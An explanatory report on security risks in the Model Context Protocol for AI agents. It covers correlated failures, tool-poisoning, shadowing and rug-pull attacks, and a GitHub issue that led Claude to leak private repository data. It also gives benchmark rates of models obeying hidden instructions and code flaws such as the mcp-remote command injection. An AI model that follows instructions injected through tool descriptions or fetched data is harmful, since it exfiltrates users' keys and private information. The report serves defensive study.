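# Shared tool protocols for AI agents as a common target for attack

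## How agents call tools, and why a shared protocol concentrates risk

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act. The model only produces text, so to read a file, search a database or send an email, it writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program performs the action and returns the result. Each action the model can request is called a tool. Much of the AI industry now connects models to tools through one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024.

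A common standard saves developers much repeated work. It also leads otherwise unrelated organisations to use the same libraries and catalogues of installable software, and often to make the same mistakes, so a single flaw can affect many of them. It is harder to say whether the standard makes agents less safe overall, because it also draws more people to look for flaws and allows one fix to work for everyone.

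### From custom connectors to one protocol

If N AI applications each need to reach M tools, and every pairing needs its own connector, developers must write and maintain N × M connectors. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of 10 applications and 100 tools, which need 1,000 connectors. Under a common protocol, each application and each tool implements its side of the protocol once, so the same ecosystem needs only 110 implementations. Anthropic said it released MCP because every new data source had needed a custom implementation.

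Two features that OpenAI introduced in 2023 had already solved part of the problem. Function calling lets a developer describe functions to a model and receive structured requests to run them. ChatGPT plugins allowed outside companies to offer their services inside the chatbot. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, places plugins halfway between hand-written connecting code and an open standard. Plugins gave tools a regular form but tied developers to one company's models.

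Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) recall in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer, pitched the idea to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. The design borrows from the Language Server Protocol, which lets code editors support many programming languages through one interface. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described the first working version, in which the Claude desktop app started small programs on the user's own computer and exchanged messages with them.

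Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, starting with its toolkit for building agents, with ChatGPT's desktop app to follow (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). In April, the technology site Neowin reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said Google would support MCP in its Gemini models. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund inside the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after Kubernetes and other widely used open-source software. The new foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). No single vendor now owns the standard. Its maintainers can change the specification and the official code, but they cannot make anyone install the changes.

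Usage has grown quickly, though most of the figures count downloads of the official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made libraries developers use to build MCP software. The project's announcement of the transfer, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported over 97 million downloads a month. The maintainers' release notes of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion a month, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky reported more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. More than 4.5 billion of the roughly 5 billion downloads since launch came in the second year. The counts do not all cover the same programming languages, and they do not show how many people use MCP, because an automated build system may download the same library many times a day.

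Tool calls are better evidence of use than library downloads. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The January total is unpublished, but the increase rules out the possibility that developers download the libraries and never use them.

The number of tools on offer has also risen. On 15 November 2026, Gupta counted 64,935 servers, the programs that offer tools, in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue that maps names to installable software or services. The maintainers had put the figure at close to 2,000 a year earlier. Use is concentrated in a few of these servers. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a tracker that matches registry listings to download counts, could measure 24,806 listings in early December 2026. Ten of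 them accounted for 64.4 million of the 99.1 million installs in 30 days, or about 65%. The tracker had no reading for another 53,334 listings, so the true share may be lower. Still, a flaw in one of those ten packages would matter much more than a flaw in one of the thousands with few installs.

### One tool call from start to finish

MCP defines three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a chat app or a code editor. The server offers tools. The client is the host's connection to one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients. For example, a traveller who has added a railway timetable server to an assistant asks when the next train leaves Lisbon's Oriente station. The example is invented, but its messages follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification's page on tools.

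The host first connects to the server, either over the internet or through the local (stdio) transport, in which the host starts the server as a program on the same machine. A local server usually runs with the user's permissions and can open any file the user can, so the user is trusting whoever wrote the program and whoever delivered it. With a remote server, the user trusts the company that operates it, and the company relies on the login credentials that the client presents.

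The client then asks what the server can do, and the server replies with a list. One entry might look like this, in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "next_departures",
  "description": "List the next trains leaving a station",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["station"]
  }
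}
```

The second field is the tool description, which describes to the model what a tool does and how to call it. At this step the host relies on the server's description. Nothing in the exchange proves that the code behind `next_departures` looks up trains, or that it does nothing else. A server can also announce new or altered tools at any time, so the tools a user approved one week may differ from those available the next.

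Next the host puts the descriptions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything, along with the traveller's question and the host's own instructions. This step is where MCP differs most from older ways of connecting software. A conventional program ignores what a description says, but a language model reads it and cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. In a prompt injection attack, text from an untrusted source enters the context and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. Researchers call this tool poisoning when the text is in a tool description, and it gives the server's author some of the authority that belongs to the user.

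The model now decides that the timetable tool fits the question and asks for it by name. The client turns that choice into a message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "next_departures",
    "arguments": { "station": "Lisboa Oriente" }
  }
}
```

(Since the revision of July 2026, each request also carries some metadata about the client, which the example leaves out.) The traveller is trusting the model to choose sensibly and the host to stop it when it does not. The Model Context Protocol tools page says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, which in specifications of this kind leaves room for exceptions. The overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), is stricter and requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. It also states that MCP cannot enforce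 this at the level of the protocol, which leaves the duty to whoever writes the host. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the main defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one. How well it works depends on how carefully the user reads the prompt.

The server receives the station's name and queries the railway's database, perhaps with its own password or access key. The railway trusts the server because the server has these credentials. The server processes the request on the assumption that it reflects what a person wants. But it receives only the arguments, not the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a call made to answer a traveller's question from one caused by injected text. The standard requires servers to validate their inputs and control access, which can catch a malformed request or a caller without permission, but not a well-formed request that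 a permitted caller makes for a bad reason.

Finally, the server returns its result, such as a line of text listing a train at 14:09, and the host adds it to the context so that the model can answer. At this step the traveller relies on both the server and whoever wrote the material it fetched. For a timetable, that is the railway. For a tool that opens web pages or reads incoming email, it may be any stranger, which creates a second route for prompt injection even when the server is not malicious. The standard advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, but it is much harder to check that a paragraph of email contains no instructions than to check that a departure time has the form of a time.

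Very little could go wrong with a single harmless server, but a host can connect to many servers at once, and the text from all of them goes to the same model. In security engineering, a component's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. If the traveller's assistant also has tools for email and company accounts, the timetable server's blast radius may include both, because the server's text can influence a model that can use those tools.

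### Skills and agent-to-agent messages

Two newer kinds of connection extend the same chain of trust. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular task. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) explains that skills are needed because tool descriptions convey what a server can do, but not how to handle a specific job such as redesigning an online shop from end to end. Since November 2026, an MCP server has been able to supply skills to Claude along with its tools, in a public test version. The skills update with the server, and the user has nothing separate to install. This is convenient, but it also means that a bad change reaches users by the same route and as quickly as a good one.

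The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass work to one another, including between companies. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, according to the newsletter TinyFish. Gaire and colleagues treat it as a complement to MCP, with MCP handling tool use and A2A handling coordination between agents. An agent can also present itself to another agent as an MCP server, in which case the calling agent trusts both the server program and the model behind it.

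### What separate deployments can have in common

A deployment here means one organisation's working installation of an agent and its tools. If we know only that two deployments both use MCP, we can infer little about whether they would fail together. They can share at least five different things, and how harm spreads and who can stop it depend on which of these they share.

Implementations of a shared protocol always have its specification in common. If the specification permits something unsafe or leaves a necessary check optional, software can follow it fully and still be open to attack. Only the maintainers can amend the specification, and amendments take effect slowly because existing software doesn't change until someone updates it. The maintainers also build in delay so that developers can plan. Features they deprecated in July 2026 will keep working for at least twelve months.

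Many deployments also share code. A mistake in an official SDK ends up in every application built with the affected version, even if the application's own developers made no error. Such a flaw usually receives a CVE, a public catalogue number for a known software vulnerability, which lets everyone who runs the code check whether they have the faulty version. The library's maintainers can write a single fix, but each application's developer must then adopt it, and users must install the update if the software runs on their own machines.

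A registry creates a different dependence. Someone who publishes a harmful package under a plausible name, or takes over a trusted publisher's account, can reach people who have never heard of the attacker and believe they are installing something familiar. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. The registry's operator can delete the listing within minutes of learning about it, but this does not remove the copies people have already installed.

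Some organisations pay a hosting company to run their servers, and the host may hold many customers' access keys in one place. A break-in there exposes even customers whose own code is sound. The host can repair its systems for all customers at once without asking them to do anything, which no library maintainer can do. But if the intruder has already copied the keys, someone must also cancel and replace each one.

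A shared programming habit is the hardest case to foresee. Two developers who use different languages and no common library can omit the same check because a tutorial they both followed omitted it or because the need for it is not obvious. With no common component to repair, each flaw needs its own report and fix, but an attacker needs to learn the pattern only once. Gaire and colleagues make this point about MCP in general, arguing that because the interface is standard, an exploit that works against one implementation can be repeated against many.

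These categories overlap. A registry package contains code, which may include an SDK, and a hosting company may run it. The right response to an incident still depends on which of them carried the harm, because a shared library can be patched, while a shared habit requires better guidance or scanning every server individually.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

To see what sharing changes about risk and what it doesn't, consider 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance per year of having a serious flaw that someone exploits. Suppose first that each deployment has its own connector, written separately, so that failures are independent. The expected number of compromises is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3. Most years would have between 5 and 15 compromises, and fewer than 2 years in 1,000 would have more than 20.

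If all 1,000 deployments instead share one connector with the same 1% chance of a flaw each year, the expected number compromised is still 10, but either all of them are compromised in a given year or none are. The variance rises to 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900, and the standard deviation is about 99. Real ecosystems lie between these extremes, so the table adds a case with ten independent connectors serving 100 deployments each.

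| Arrangement | Expected compromises per year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with none | Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate connectors | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 10 connectors, 100 deployments each | 10 | 31.5 | 90.4% | effectively zero |
| 1 shared connector | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

Even a fairly weak correlation between failures matters. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two deployments, N their number and p the yearly chance of failure for each, the variance is N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]. Setting ρ to 0 or 1 gives the first and last rows. At a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation is 10.4, more than three times the independent figure. Nobody comparing two organisations would notice a correlation that small, but across 1,000 of them it accounts for most of the variance. This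 is one reason to take shared habits seriously even where organisations share no code.

Each company's own risk is 1% in every row. A manager who considers only that risk has no reason to avoid the connector that everyone else uses, and the saving in labour is a good reason to choose it. The difference between the rows matters to those who must cope with all the failures together, such as specialist firms that respond to break-ins, insurers, or members of the public who depend on several of the affected organisations.

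The shared arrangement is worse on average only if harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous compromises. If 1,000 compromises at once are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one, average harm is the same with or without sharing. There are fair reasons to expect harm to grow faster, since few people can investigate a break-in and organisations often rely on one another as a fallback. However, sharing can also make diagnosis easier, because investigators need to diagnose a common cause only once, even if it produces a thousand failures, whereas ten unrelated failures need ten diagnoses.

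The model's weakest assumption is probably that the yearly chance of failure stays at 1% whether people share a connector or use separate ones. Attackers respond to incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a usable flaw takes $20,000 of effort and each compromised deployment is worth $100 to the attacker. Searching for a flaw in a connector with one user would lose money, but searching in one with 1,000 users could return $100,000. Attackers therefore have reason to put more effort into a shared connector, which pushes its yearly chance of failure above 1%.

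Defenders can divide their costs in the same way. A $50,000 security review is too expensive for most single deployments but comes to $50 each when 1,000 share it, and outside researchers have more reason to study code that many people run. Popular code may still go unreviewed, because each user may leave it to the others to pay. The evidence that MCP gets this kind of review is suggestive at best. Gupta counted 87 security advisories in the project's official code repositories between 1 January and 15 November 2026, 39 of them rated high or critical. The count alone can't show whether code that everyone depends on has a great many flaws or people are looking hard and publishing what they find.

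Suppose review makes the shared connector ten times safer than a separate one, with a 0.1% chance of failure per year. The expected number of compromises falls from 10 to 1. But the standard deviation is about 32, still ten times that of the separate connectors, because a failure, though rarer, still compromises every deployment. To reduce the damage when that happens, defenders have to limit what an attacker can reach through each compromised deployment, or repair most deployments before the attacker reaches them.

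Whether sharing a connector is safer overall may therefore depend on how quickly flaws are repaired. The strongest practical argument for sharing is that one correction can protect all 1,000 deployments, but each is protected only once the fix is in place there. That could happen the same afternoon for a hosted service but take months for a library inside other people's products. In the meantime, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw.

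The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the review and repair that a common protocol makes possible outweigh the attention and exposure it attracts. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the first real evidence on this question. For each incident, it matters what the victims shared, how the harm spread between them and who could stop it. It matters just as much whether an attacker did damage or a researcher showed that one could, since a flaw repaired before anyone exploits it counts in favour of a shared protocol.

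## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, about four months after MCP's release, the security company Invariant Labs described an attack on agents that uses hostile instructions in a tool description and needs no bug in anyone's code. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack tool poisoning. The attack exploits a feature of the specification that the exposed deployments share, so an organisation can be vulnerable whichever libraries it uses, and no single update fixes the problem.

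The evidence so far is almost all experimental. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, cites community reports of poisoned descriptions in two server registries. However, one registry scan detected no overt poisoning. In the cases below, researchers attacked their own accounts and machines.

### The April 2025 experiments

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs wrote a server with one tool, which added two numbers. The tool also took a free-text input, and its description contained hidden instructions to the model about what to put there. They connected the server to Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, and had the agent use the tool for a simple sum. The agent read a private SSH key, which can unlock other computers, and Cursor's MCP settings file, which often holds the credentials for a user's other servers. It then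 sent the contents to the malicious server in the free-text input.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary. Even the expanded view did not show the full input, which included the stolen key. To the user, the call appeared only to add two numbers.

Models treat tool descriptions as authoritative partly because a good description often has to include instructions. A railway timetable server may require the model to look up a station's code before requesting departures, and a model that ignored this instruction would use the tool badly. The format does not distinguish such an instruction from one to open an unrelated file. Shen and colleagues point out that the description field is free text that the protocol does not validate, and that the same is true of the descriptions of individual inputs.

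The second experiment involved a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false rules about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the agent addressed it to the attacker, even if the user had named someone else. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. The attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, so the conversation may show only calls to trusted tools.

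Some hosts ask users to approve a server when they install it. That approval covers only the tool descriptions the server sent at the time, and the server can send different ones the next time the host requests them. A harmful change made after approval is called a rug pull. Invariant Labs compared it to what can happen in public package indexes, where a publisher can upload a harmful version of a program after a harmless one. The change is even easier with a remote server, because the operator can make it without installing anything new on the user's machine.

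A rug pull can change a tool's code and leave its description alone. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) describe a hypothetical wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number while its code starts searching the user's documents for financial files. The attacker needs no prompt injection, because the user already trusts the tool and nothing prompts the host to request approval again.

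Invariant Labs sells software that monitors agents, so it had a commercial interest in warning about the attack. But the attack was simple enough for other groups to repeat, and they have since measured how often it works.

### Hostile text from an honest server

Eight weeks later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack that did not tamper with tool descriptions. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent work with whatever the user's account can access. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

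Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They filed an issue on the game that contained instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public game, where the attacker could read it. The leak included the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

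GitHub's server worked as designed, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reported that the demonstration exploited no bug in it. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its own by patching the server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison blamed a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

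In August 2025, GitHub announced that its MCP server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This makes it harder for an attacker to steal a key by the same route, but a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like a key, so the check would probably miss it. Shen and colleagues report a real attack on a developer that appears to be the same case, but Invariant Labs' own account describes a test with no outside victim.

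Poisoned descriptions and poisoned data are both prompt injection, but they call for different defences. A poisoned description comes from the server's author or from someone who has taken over the server. It is present as soon as the agent connects, whatever the user asks for, so a host can inspect it in advance, keep a copy and check it for changes. Poisoned data can come from anyone able to write an email, a web page or a bug report. It enters only when the agent fetches it, and nobody can approve it beforehand because the data is supposed to be new each time. Choosing reputable servers is a reasonable protection against poisoned descriptions, but it would not have helped the user in the GitHub demonstration, who had chosen the official server.

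### How often models obey

In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues published *MCPTox*, the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions. They wrote 1,348 malicious cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to the server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

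Models were often more vulnerable in more capable settings. The small open model Qwen3-8b obeyed the hidden instructions in 14.0% of cases with step-by-step reasoning turned off and in 41.8% with it turned on. Outright refusals were rare, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden text and carried on with the user's request. This is less reassuring than a refusal because nobody learns that an attack took place.

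Wang and colleagues also showed that a model's response to poisoned data is a poor guide to its response to poisoned descriptions. They moved hostile text into tool descriptions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that places attacks in tool results. Qwen3-8b with reasoning followed the hostile instructions 0.1% of the time. Their explanation is that a tool's result is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, while a description is one piece of background among many.

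*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) is the most recent large measurement. Its tests, run on 22–24 July 2026, combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software set-ups. Eleven of the set-ups were frameworks (libraries for building agents), and the other was OpenAI's plain programming interface. Each agent connected to a legitimate server with file and web tools and to a malicious server, and could read a folder containing a planted secret. A monitored web server stood in for the attacker's address and logged whatever it received.

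The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 trials that gave a usable result, and in 27.2% of those in the class that relied directly on poisoned descriptions. The overall figure is better read as a measure of how often agents did what the attacker wanted than of how often secrets were stolen. Of the 2,113 successes, 255 ended with the planted secret reaching the monitored server, and another 487 contacted the server without delivering the secret. In the other 1,371, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but many of these calls went to dummy tools that sent nothing on.

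The model made an enormous difference, as this selection from the July 2026 results shows.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did twice as badly as its predecessor. Resistance evidently depends on what a developer trains for, not on general progress alone. The best figures may also overstate how broadly models resist attacks, because Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, which newer models may have met in training, and attackers can write new ones. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text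 as a prompt injection but carried out the instruction anyway.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed hidden instructions 70.9% of the time in the August 2025 study and 3.6% of the time in July 2026. The scenarios and surrounding software differed, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether each model could finish the task without an attack, so some low scores may reflect poor tool use. GPT-5.5's rates also vary widely between studies. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran nine models in the same agent for *COPEX*, a benchmark published in October 2026. Two of its 25 attack types work through tool descriptions, one by prompting needless extra calls and the other by altering the user's inputs. Across the nine models, the first succeeded 51.9% of the time and the second 43.0%. The respective rates, each based on 15 trials, were 80.0% and 66.7% for GPT-5.5,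 and 40.0% and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The same benchmark includes a rug pull, which succeeded in 56.3% of trials on average and in 53.3% with GPT-5.5. Its overall success rate of 64.4% is not a measure of tool poisoning, because some of its attacks happen in parts of the system that no model can see. (The authors also use the name "tool poisoning" for something else, a server that returns faked results from security checks.)

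### Whether the application makes a difference

People use these models through applications, which may filter tool descriptions, ask for approval or block certain actions. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, published in March 2026, Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven such applications, which they had tested in November 2025. (They call them clients, though MCP's own term is hosts.) They used four poisoned tools, meant to make the agent read sensitive files, log the user's other tool calls, show a disguised link to a phishing site, or download and run a script. They rated each outcome safe, partial or unsafe.

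| Application | Reading files | Logging tool use | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | safe | partial | safe | safe |
| Cline | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Continue | safe | safe | partial | safe |
| Gemini CLI | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Claude Code | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Langflow | partial | partial | safe | partial |
| Cursor | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

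Cursor failed all four tests, including one closely modelled on the adding tool that Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier. Five of the seven applications accepted descriptions without checking them.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't establish this because the applications ran different models. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used its default mix of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. The study also gives only one verdict for each combination, with no rate over repeated trials. The two unsafe verdicts for remote scripts are weaker evidence than they seem, since Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed" to. The authors credit refusals by the model for blocking the theft of files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue.

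Shaikh and Montaruli did hold the models constant. Nine of their 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked descriptions on purpose. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety. These results suggest that resistance comes mainly from the model, but two of the frameworks did much better by accident. Pydantic AI had an attack success rate of 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped some attacks before the model read anything. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Software can therefore prevent a good deal of harm by blocking actions, though few of the tested products were designed to do so.

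### Is this MCP's fault?

Willison argued in April 2025 that the deeper problem is that language models will trust any text that sounds convincing. He said combining tools that can act for a user with text from untrusted sources gives attackers a way to use those tools under any protocol. Measurements support his account of the mechanism, since changing the model while keeping the same protocol moved the success rate from 49.7% to 0.4%. The GitHub attack would also work against any agent that could read issues and publish changes, however it was connected.

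MCP gives untrusted text a regular route to the model. Before MCP, a developer who wrote a connector by hand usually wrote its description too, so the text came from the same organisation as the agent. With MCP, outsiders write the descriptions in a standard field that every host reads in the same way, and a user can connect servers from several owners to one model in a few minutes. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher's analysis, identifies discovery at runtime as the main difference from earlier ways of connecting tools. An agent can find a new tool and read its description after the agent's developers have finished their work. Shadowing and rug pulls both depend on these features.

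*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies WebMCP, a related protocol that lets web pages offer tools to agents, and gives some evidence that better models won't stop every attack. It compares older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rate of attacks that relied on the wording of a description varied widely between models, but attacks that exploited the way tools are registered still succeeded almost every time.

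Willison's argument also leaves open who should fix the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's official SDK answered that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing each tool call, since an attacker would control any notice that a tool had changed. LangChain, the most widely used of the tested frameworks, replied that a library meant to pass information along was the wrong place to validate it. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said their software treats MCP servers as trusted.

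Each answer is defensible on its own. A library that silently rewrote descriptions would break legitimate tools, and no program is safe from every component its owner chooses to trust. But together they leave the model as the only working defence in most deployments. The model is also a shared component. If thousands of organisations use the same hosted model, a single update by its developer can strengthen or weaken resistance to injection for all of them. Shaikh and Montaruli add that no model provider guarantees such resistance in its contracts.

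### Showing, re-approving and signing descriptions

Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the full description and make clear which parts the model will read. This is easy to do and would expose a crude attack to anyone who looked, but few people will. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input before a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values. They also found that people who approve many calls a day tend to stop reading. Showing descriptions probably helps most in organisations where one person reviews a server for many users.

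Automatic scanning can replace some manual review of tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine wrongly flagged descriptions directed the model to another tool, which a helpful description may need to do. Birhan and colleagues used a language model as the scanner instead. When it checked both the user's request and everything the tools supplied, the average attack success rate across eight kinds of attack fell from 80.6% to 41.2%. But for the two kinds that work through descriptions, the rate went from 75% to 70% and from 55% to 60%. Each of these four figures comes from only 20 trials, so the changes could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

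Asking users for approval again when a tool's description changes is a more direct answer to rug pulls. The host stores a hash of each approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and compares it with a new hash whenever the server sends its list. The host does not have to rely on the server to announce the change, which addresses the objection from MCP's maintainers. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined in 2026 made this comparison, although Invariant Labs had proposed it in April 2025. The comparison misses descriptions that were already hostile when approved, and it misses new code behind an unchanged description. Legitimate servers also revise their descriptions, so users would have to judge many harmless changes to catch a rare bad one.

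The most developed proposal is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues published in June 2025. A tool's provider uses a secret key to sign the whole definition, including the name, description, input format, version and permissions. The client checks the signature with the matching public key before the user or the model sees the tool. Once the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and a hash, and asks for approval again if either changes. In a variant built on OAuth, a common standard for delegated logins, a central identity service verifies providers and can withdraw their credentials after an incident.

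A signature proves who wrote a definition and that nobody has altered it since. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonation, where a malicious tool poses as a trusted company's product. A signature works well against this unless the attacker steals the company's key. It does much less against the attack Invariant Labs described, because the author of the malicious adding tool could have signed the definition, including its hidden instructions, with their own key. ETDI can also cover a hash of the tool's technical interface, which would reveal some changes that leave the description the same. But a tool that accepts the same inputs and returns the same outputs while copying the data elsewhere would still pass that check.

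The paper acknowledges that providers must protect their keys, that checks add delay, and that someone has to explain each new approval to users in terms they can follow. Adoption may be the hardest part. Until most servers sign their definitions, a client that blocks unsigned tools would lose most of MCP's usefulness, and one that only warns about them would give users another warning to click through.

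## Flaws in shared code: mcp-remote in 2025 and the official SDKs in 2026

Tool poisoning works only if a model follows hostile text, but flaws in the code around the model don't depend on this, because that code runs the same way however well the model resists. In July 2025 the software company JFrog reported a bug in mcp-remote, an MCP connector, and its maintainer fixed it in a single release. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that the official MCP SDKs start any program that an application names. Anthropic replied that this was expected, and by May 2026 it had changed only its written guidance.

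### The mcp-remote bug

Many early MCP hosts could use only local servers, which they started themselves. The mcp-remote program was a way around this limit. It runs on the user's machine, where the host treats it as a local server, and passes messages to and from a server elsewhere on the internet. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), it worked with Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in agent, and it appeared in documentation from Cloudflare and Auth0. Users of three competing products therefore relied on the same small program. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means that an outsider can run programs on someone else's computer.)

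The flaw was in how mcp-remote handled logins. When a remote server requires a login, mcp-remote gets the login page's address from that server and opens it in the user's browser. The affected versions did not check that this was an ordinary web address. On Windows, they opened it through PowerShell, a program that runs typed commands, which would also run a command hidden in the address. A hostile server could therefore run any command on the user's machine. On macOS and Linux, JFrog showed only that an attacker could start programs with limited control over what they did, though it thought further research might achieve more.

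All this happened while mcp-remote was connecting, before the model had received any tool descriptions, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. A host that asked for approval before each tool call wouldn't have helped either, because the attack did not involve a tool call.

Three pieces of code contributed to the flaw. A function in the official TypeScript SDK took the login address from the server and checked only that it had the general form of an address. Then mcp-remote passed the address to a widely used package for opening files and links, which passed it to PowerShell. Each piece worked roughly as intended, but none guarded against an address written by an attacker. The maintainer of mcp-remote could still fix the flaw alone, because every dangerous address had to pass through his program.

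JFrog described two ways a user might encounter a hostile server. The user could connect to a server that was malicious from the start or that an attacker had taken over. Or the user could reach a legitimate server over an unencrypted connection, which would let someone on the same local network alter its replies. JFrog considered the second case likely inside organisations, where people tend to trust servers on their own network.

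The bug, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog rated it 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Glen Maddern, the project's main maintainer, promptly fixed it in version 0.1.16. JFrog's sample configuration names mcp-remote without a version number, so a new installation would normally get the fixed version. However, a copy already on a user's machine could remain in use until someone replaced it.

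On 10 July 2025, the day after JFrog's announcement, headlines gave the number of downloads, as in The Hacker News' *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025). The number of people at risk was probably far smaller, because a download count is not a count of users and the attack worked only if the program connected to a hostile server or used an unencrypted connection. An assessment in the official CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication. JFrog called its work the first full remote code execution of this kind in a "real-world scenario", by which it meant an attack on software that people really use, though the machine it attacked was its own.

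MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, also had a serious flaw that summer. Versions before 0.14.1 accepted requests without authentication, so an outsider who could get a request to the Inspector could make it start a program on the developer's computer. The maintainers accepted this as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-49596, and began requiring a secret token with each request. The Inspector still starts whatever program the developer names, because that is how it tests a local server, but the fix restricts who can name the program. The argument over the SDKs is largely about who should be responsible for that restriction.

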